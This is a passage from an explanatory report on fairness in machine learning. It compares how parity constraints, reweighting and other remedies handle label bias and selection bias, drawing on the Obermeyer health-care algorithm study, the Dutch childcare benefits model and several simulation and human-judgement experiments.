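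They also see a problem if the assumption is true. The fairest model can then be found by choosing the right thresholds, so many of the more complicated methods are unnecessary. They cite experiments by Goethals and colleagues in which several fairness methods changed the order within groups, often for no apparent reason. Changing that order conflicts with the assumption on which these methods rest.

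We can't tell from the biased data whether the order is right, because checking it requires the fair probabilities. In the earlier example of the record-keeper who distrusted successful members of Group B, L appears to be the better feature in the records, and nothing in Group B's own data contradicts this.

### Cost as a measure of need

Outside evidence identified the bias in the American health-care algorithm. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs, predictions and target for patients at a large academic hospital. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

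The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year. A developer with only the insurance data would have found little sign of bias, because Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, that care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues then linked the scores to electronic health records. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings than white patients with the same score. Yet they cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The health records revealed a label bias that the researchers could not have detected from the cost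 data alone.

A parity check would not have revealed the problem. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' was at the 50th, a small gap. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the hospital already identified them for the programme at a higher rate than white patients. Equal selection rates would have reduced their share to about 12%. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%. Parity fails here because the groups differed in need, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions for Black patients and 1.2 for white patients.

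The bias probably also changed how patients were ranked within each group. Obermeyer and colleagues list transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, and trust in doctors among the likely reasons why equally ill patients incur different costs. These factors also vary among Black patients, so a lower threshold for Black patients would still have favoured those with better access to care.

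Changing the label addresses this more directly. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted total cost and 26.7% under one that predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model looked worse when judged by cost, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Recorded diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so even this label may understate the needs of patients with poor access to care.

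### Tips, checks and the Dutch benefits model

The Dutch childcare benefits case is harder to diagnose. Favier and colleagues suspect selection bias because the training data included citizens' tips, but the primary sources complicate this. The fraud register that held these tips had 542,284 entries, according to *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The table for tips held 9% of the entries, and some of those came from the police and prosecutors. The authority also cites a ministerial statement that the register was used for the "initial filling" of the benefits model in 2013. But the register only opened in November of that year, seven months after the model came into use, although it took over entries from an older register.

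Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes the training data differently. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. At first these were mostly applications that staff had checked by hand. Later they included cases the model itself had selected and others that staff had chosen at random.

These sources of data would distort the sample in different ways. A neighbour who sends a tip, or an official who picks a file on suspicion, may act on knowledge or prejudice that the model's features don't capture, so whether a person enters the sample can depend on the label even among people with identical features. When the model selects cases by its own score, entry depends only on the features, so the sample keeps the correct share of errors among applicants with the same features.

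The labels were doubtful too. The ministry concedes that officials wrongly cut benefits when applicants didn't send documents or when the office failed to record them properly. A follow-up study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports that officials reduced or stopped 60% to 70% of the benefits in the applications that the model selected. Officials had requested documents in 448 of 600 sampled childcare cases. The reply was missing or incomplete in 221 of these, and officials sent a reminder in only 71. A correct application with missing papers could therefore be labelled incorrect. If applicants who read little Dutch were more likely to miss such letters, the labels would also be biased against them.

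The register contained unreliable accusations. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) quotes an employee of the tax office's small-business directorate who thought nine in ten tips were untrue. The directorate still registered every tip and did not record the outcome of any investigation. The benefits office entered only about 10% of the messages it received.

*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis from April 2022, reports that people without Dutch nationality made up 21% of those the model selected for childcare benefit checks, but only 4% of all recipients. For rent benefits, the figures were 31% and 7%. The model therefore selected non-Dutch applicants disproportionately, but these figures don't measure how often those applicants made mistakes. The analysis attributes part of the difference to demographics, because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits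 and so risk having to repay the most.

Nationality was one of the model's inputs until the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. Being non-Dutch raised the risk score, but the ministry reports that this effect weakened over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-Dutch people. One would expect this if the early examples had contained too many incorrect applications from non-Dutch people. But the ministry also points to better guidance for applicants, some of it in other languages, which may have reduced the real number of mistakes. It concludes only that it can't rule out bias.

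The follow-up study explicitly does not judge whether the model was right to select particular applicants. A random sample of applications, checked with equal care for every nationality, would provide better evidence, because tips and earlier suspicions would not affect who was included. The 2022 analysis recommends random samples and control groups for future models.

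## What experiments with known bias have found

Because nobody observes the fair distribution, researchers compare the remedies by taking data they treat as fair, adding a known bias to the training set, and testing the trained models on the fair labels. In most of these experiments, parity constraints improved models trained on mislabelled data but overcorrected when the bias came from how the sample was selected. The results for reweighting are less consistent. Parity constraints did worse when the wrong labels came from people's actual judgements.

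### The simulation by Wick and colleagues

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) generated artificial people, each with features, a group, a true label and a recorded label. The features and true labels were independent of the group, so the groups had equal base rates in the fair distribution. The researchers varied how often the recorded label was wrong and averaged their results over ten random datasets.

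They compared six systems. Three served as reference points: an ordinary classifier trained on the recorded labels, the same classifier trained on the true labels, and random guesses in the recorded proportions. The other three were designed to achieve parity. One added the squared parity gap in average scores, measured on the training set, to the loss function. Another did the same but measured the gap on separate unlabelled data. The third was a logistic regression trained with Kamiran and Calders's weights. They measured parity by dividing Group B's acceptance rate by Group A's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of the positives it finds.

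When scored on the mislabelled data, models with ratios near 1 sometimes did worse than the ordinary classifier. When scored on the true labels, the same models did better than the ordinary classifier, and their advantage grew with the amount of mislabelling. Fairness appeared to reduce performance because the biased labels were treated as the truth.

Wick and colleagues found the same pattern on COMPAS, where they treated the recorded labels as true and then added errors. Base rates differ between the groups, so they equalised the rates by dropping people from the test data. When they kept the original base rates, parity lowered accuracy at first and helped only once the added mislabelling was severe enough.

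The selection experiment kept mislabelling at 20% and made positive training examples less likely to belong to Group B. The test data and the unlabelled data had no selection bias. As selection became more severe, the ordinary classifier increasingly favoured Group A. The classifier with a parity penalty on the training set increasingly favoured Group B and lost accuracy on the true and the recorded labels. With the penalty on unlabelled data, the ratio stayed close to 1 throughout, and the model was more accurate than the ordinary classifier.

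This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because it also includes a constant 20% mislabelling. The mislabelling can't explain why the penalty overshot, since acceptance rates don't depend on labels. But some of the accuracy gained from the unlabelled data may have come from repairing the labels.

Wick and colleagues report that reweighting also overshot, which is harder to explain. By their description, positives moved from Group B to Group A, so the overall share of positives stayed the same. In that case, Kamiran and Calders's weights exactly reverse the selection. The mislabelling should make little difference. If true probabilities are spread evenly, half of Group B's positives move to Group A, and a fifth of the rest are mislabelled, then the weights give nearly equal thresholds of 0.525 for Group A and 0.528 for Group B.

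Favier and colleagues attribute the overshoot to both methods seeking parity on the biased sample. That explains the penalty's overshoot, but reweighting doesn't force acceptance rates to be equal. A few paragraphs later, they contradict this account by writing that reweighting addressed the selection bias but failed on the label bias.

The invented population also shows why the ordinary classifier's score on the recorded labels first fell and then rose as mislabelling increased. There, an ordinary model agrees with 80% of Group B's labels when they are all correct, 69% when three eighths of the positives are mislabelled, and 100% when all the positives are, because it then only needs to reject the whole group. A high score on biased labels can therefore result from extreme bias.

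One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called it a critical limitation that the method assumes the unlabelled data are fair, and asked how a developer would obtain such data. The meta-review found the experiments weak but recommended acceptance for the ideas. Even so, the success of the penalty on unlabelled data confirms that measuring parity on the population avoids the overshoot.

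### Reweighting and random forests

Favier and colleagues ran a similar simulation using methods from AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit. They generated the group and the label independently, so base rates were equal, and then used the group and label to generate each feature separately. Unlike Wick and colleagues, they didn't require people with the same features to have equal chances. They added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, tested every model on fair data, and averaged the results of ten runs.

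The comparison included an ordinary random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and four fairness methods.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | Penalises a model if a second model can guess the group from its predictions | Best overall under label bias, but harmed one group under selection bias |
| Learned fair representations | Re-encodes the features to hide the group | Similar pattern but weaker, with poor accuracy under both biases |
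| Disparate impact remover | Adjusts each feature so that its distribution is the same in both groups | Less affected by increasing bias than the others |
| Kamiran and Calders's weights | Makes the label independent of the group in the weighted sample | Poor under both kinds of bias |

Adversarial debiasing behaved as the theory predicts for a method that pursues parity during training. Favier and colleagues suspect that the disparate impact remover did well because it adjusts features one at a time, which is also how they generated the features in their data.

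They had expected reweighting to fail under label bias but work under selection bias, and they have no theoretical explanation for its failure there. They suggest that a random forest may be less sensitive to weights than other models are. This is plausible if the trees grow without limit. When a tree keeps splitting until each final group of examples has only one label, it predicts that label for the group whatever the weights are, although the weights can still affect where the tree splits.

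Later experiments indicate that the problem does not affect all random forests. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) limited their trees to six levels and required at least ten examples at the end of each branch. Reweighting then improved both accuracy and fairness on a sample selected by group and label. The two studies used different data, so the limits on the trees are only a possible reason for the different results.

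### The same parity method under both kinds of bias

Legast and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, because they tested the same parity method on real student records under both kinds of bias. They chose datasets in which men and women passed at similar rates and treated the recorded results as fair. Their main examples are two Open University courses, one in science and technology with 7,040 students (82% men) and one in social science with 7,632 students (12% men). The men's pass rate was about 2.5 percentage points below the women's in each course.

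They made men Group B and added bias at levels from 0 to 1. For label bias, they subtracted a penalty from the men's scores, with some random noise, and then applied the original pass mark. For selection bias, they tried three procedures:

- Random selection removed men regardless of their results.
- Self-selection removed men with low scores more often than men with high scores. It imitates a job market in which weaker candidates from one group are less likely to apply than equally weak candidates from another.
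- "Malicious" selection removed men who had passed and women who had failed.

The experiments covered neural networks, decision trees and random forests, trained with and without eight fairness methods and tested on both biased and fair data. A given model had the same parity gap on mislabelled data as on fair data, but all three kinds of selection changed the gap. Self-selection made the models look fairer to men than they were, as one would expect from a sample with too many strong men. Malicious selection made them look less fair to men, as one would expect from a sample with too few.

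One of the eight methods reverses the model's least confident decisions, accepting more of Group B and rejecting more of Group A. It can be set to target parity, equal opportunity or a combination of error rates. On the mislabelled science course data, the parity and equal opportunity versions came closest to the fair outcome, although both looked poor when judged by the biased labels. Under malicious selection, the parity version overcorrected and disadvantaged women, while the equal opportunity version improved both accuracy and fairness.

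These results support the view that parity suits label bias, as well as Blum and Stangl's preference for equal opportunity when selection depends on group and label. They are also encouraging for parity because the label bias was not uniform. A score penalty is more likely to turn a narrow pass into a failure than to turn a distinction into one, so the chance of mislabelling depended on more than the group and the true label. However, Legast and colleagues left out methods that impose parity during training, arguing that these can deliberately select the wrong members of a minority, so they didn't retest the training penalty that Wick and colleagues used.

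Under malicious selection, the models that did best on fair data were those whose accuracy and parity gap on the biased data stayed closest to the unconstrained model's. A gap near zero on the biased data was a sign of an unfair model. Unless selection was extreme, it did little damage to unconstrained models when the features predicted well and data were plentiful. When Legast and colleagues cut the features from 17 to 9, much lower levels of selection harmed the models. Informative features also increase the fair model's gap on a selected sample, so a parity constraint can do the most damage when the unconstrained model needs the least correction.

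### Labels from human judges

Researchers who flip labels at random know exactly what bias they have added, but human prejudice may be less regular. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, collected biased labels from people instead. They started with records of students' study habits, leisure and exam results, and treated the exam results as the fair labels. Each participant saw short profiles of eight students, ranked them by expected performance and predicted their grades.

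Lenders (2024) describes the experiment in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*. Participants came mainly from social media and survey-exchange sites. Before the task, some saw examples or statistics suggesting that boys do worse at school, while others saw neither. Lenders and Calders created the biased labels by marking the two lowest-ranked students in a set as failing and the two highest-ranked as passing. The dataset has 428 boys and 428 girls.

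| | Truly passed | Of these, labelled as failing | Truly failed | Of these, labelled as passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 346 | 105 (30%) | 82 | 7 (9%) |
| Girls | 361 | 54 (15%) | 67 | 17 (25%) |

The true pass rates were 81% for boys and 84% for girls, but 58% and 76% in the biased labels. The errors weren't random within each sex. Of the 184 boys who studied less than two hours, 66 had passed but received a failing label, compared with 39 of the other 244 boys. Participants seem to have penalised boys who fitted a stereotype of the bad student.

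Lenders and Calders trained models on the biased labels and tested them on the true ones, using ten different splits of the data. Two methods that aimed for parity reduced the parity gap but made the models less accurate than no intervention at all. One, called massaging, changes the labels of people near the decision boundary. The other repeatedly adjusts the penalty for errors during training until acceptance rates are equal. Both methods looked successful when judged on the biased labels, but Lenders calls the result "window dressing" because the models accepted similar shares of boys and girls but not the students who deserved to pass.

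Situation testing did better, especially with logistic regression. It compares each student with similar students of both sexes and corrects labels that appear discriminatory. This suggests that when the bias depends on features, developers may need to identify which people have wrong labels.

This is the strongest experimental evidence against relying on parity to repair label bias, but it has weaknesses. The data cover only 856 students, so differences between methods may not carry over to other data. Also, 83% of the students passed, so a model that passed everyone would satisfy parity and be right 83% of the time, which makes accuracy a poor measure of whether a model can tell students apart. Still, the result shows that parity may not work as well as it does in simulations when people mislabel some kinds of Group B members more than others.

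### Under-representation, label bias and proxies

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) asked which faults in data make ordinary models unfair. They used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, and divided one of the tabular datasets, Adult, both by gender and by marital status. They trained logistic regressions, random forests and support vector machines on the tabular data, and neural networks on the images. None of the models had a fairness constraint, so the main experiments measure the unfairness that a constraint would have to correct.

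The researchers changed the training and validation data but not the test data, and repeated each experiment ten times. To create under-representation, they randomly removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. To create label bias, they relabelled the same proportions of that group's positives as negative. They also measured how well the other features acted as proxies, meaning how well they could identify a person's group. The measure is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect identification.

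The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the groups' acceptance rates among examples whose true label is positive. The models are logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

| Dataset and group | Proxy strength | No added bias | Whole group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
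| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing an entire group clearly widened the gap only for gender in Adult and in the chest X-rays. Relabelling did far more damage, especially where the proxies were strong. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation in training data, but add that this should not be an excuse to neglect inclusion.

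Their conclusion concerns only selection by group, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence about selection by group and label. In some datasets, the disadvantaged group was also so small (11% of Folktables and 14% of the skin images) that the models had learned mostly from the other group anyway.

The invented population shows why proxies for group membership matter. Suppose half of Group B's positives are mislabelled and the model doesn't see anyone's group. Without proxies, it has to treat all 1,000 people with H alike. It accepts all of them because 600 have a positive label, and this is the fair outcome. With a perfect proxy, it can learn each group's labels separately, so it accepts people with H in Group A and rejects everyone in Group B.

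Removing Group B from the training data would then give the fair outcome, because the model would learn from Group A's correct labels to accept H and would apply the same rule to Group B. Adding mislabelled members of Group B makes it learn the wrong rule for that group. Weak proxies can also do harm. If more than three quarters of Group B's positives are mislabelled, a model without proxies rejects everyone in both groups. Ceccon and colleagues likewise found that relabelling also lowered the acceptance rate among the advantaged group's positives on the datasets with weaker proxies.

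To test whether leaving a group out helps, they relabelled 20% of the group's positives and compared models trained with and without the group. Leaving it out reduced the gap in six of the eight cases, including by 13 points for marital status in Adult, 11 in Crime and 9 in German credit. But only the reduction for marital status was larger than its standard deviation, so the evidence for a general benefit is weak. The approach also requires one rule to suit both groups. Akpinar and colleagues simulated groups that followed different rules and found that deleting nearly all of Group B did substantial harm.

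Ceccon and colleagues recommend that developers with few reliable records from a disadvantaged group use them for testing rather than training. Legast and colleagues tried this under selection bias. After malicious selection, models trained without men had almost no gaps between the groups. They stayed accurate on the Open University data with all 17 features, except at extreme levels of bias. The models were less accurate with fewer features or on a dataset of only a few hundred students.

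### Data bias profiles and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to do so. They propose a "data bias profile", a short set of measurements that could accompany a dataset and help a provider document its checks. The present version has three:

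- representation difference, the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's
- separation difference, which indicates whether a model distinguishes positives from negatives better for the advantaged group
- proxy strength, as in the table

A developer can compute all three measurements from the biased data. When Ceccon and colleagues added one kind of bias at a time, the matching measurement rose and the others changed little on nearly all datasets. On COMPAS, however, the separation difference barely changed when they added label bias. They also found that removing the single strongest proxy greatly reduced the model's unfairness on Adult divided by marital status, which had strong proxies and signs of label bias, but made almost no difference on Folktables, which had weak proxies.

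These tests didn't include selection by group and label, which could look like other faults in the profile. If half of Group B's positives are missing from the invented population, 750 of its members remain. The representation difference is 14 points, the same as if 250 members were missing at random. For a model that can identify the groups, the separation difference is 0.16, close to the 0.19 that would result if those positives were mislabelled instead of missing. A developer who read 0.16 as label bias might impose parity on the sample and overcorrect.

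Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that the profile has no thresholds for excessive bias and that it may be impossible to distinguish bias from a real difference between groups. The profile may help a provider decide what to investigate, but it can't establish which remedy to use.

### How far simulated bias resembles real bias

Simulations can confirm that a theory's arithmetic is right and that methods work with limited data and imperfect models, but they can't confirm assumptions that the researcher has built into the data. Lenders criticises simulations in which labels change at random within a group or the groups are alike in every respect, and warns that developers may make up data to suit their algorithm. The disparate impact remover's good results may come from such data.

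Some findings depend less on these assumptions. For example, a parity constraint should overshoot in any real sample that has lost too many of the Group B members a model would accept. But how much accuracy a constraint gains or loses depends on how many applicants are borderline, how well the features predict and which people the bias affects. The simulations can't supply those facts for a particular bank.

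To study label bias, Lenders and Calders replaced random errors with human ones, although their participants weren't teachers and some had just seen stereotypes about boys. None of these experiments used human decisions to create selection bias. Legast and colleagues used data on real students but chose which ones to remove with a formula. For a better test, a lender could approve a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores and record who repaid. Researchers could then train models on the lender's ordinary approvals, with and without a parity constraint, and test them on the randomly approved applicants whom the lender would normally have rejected.
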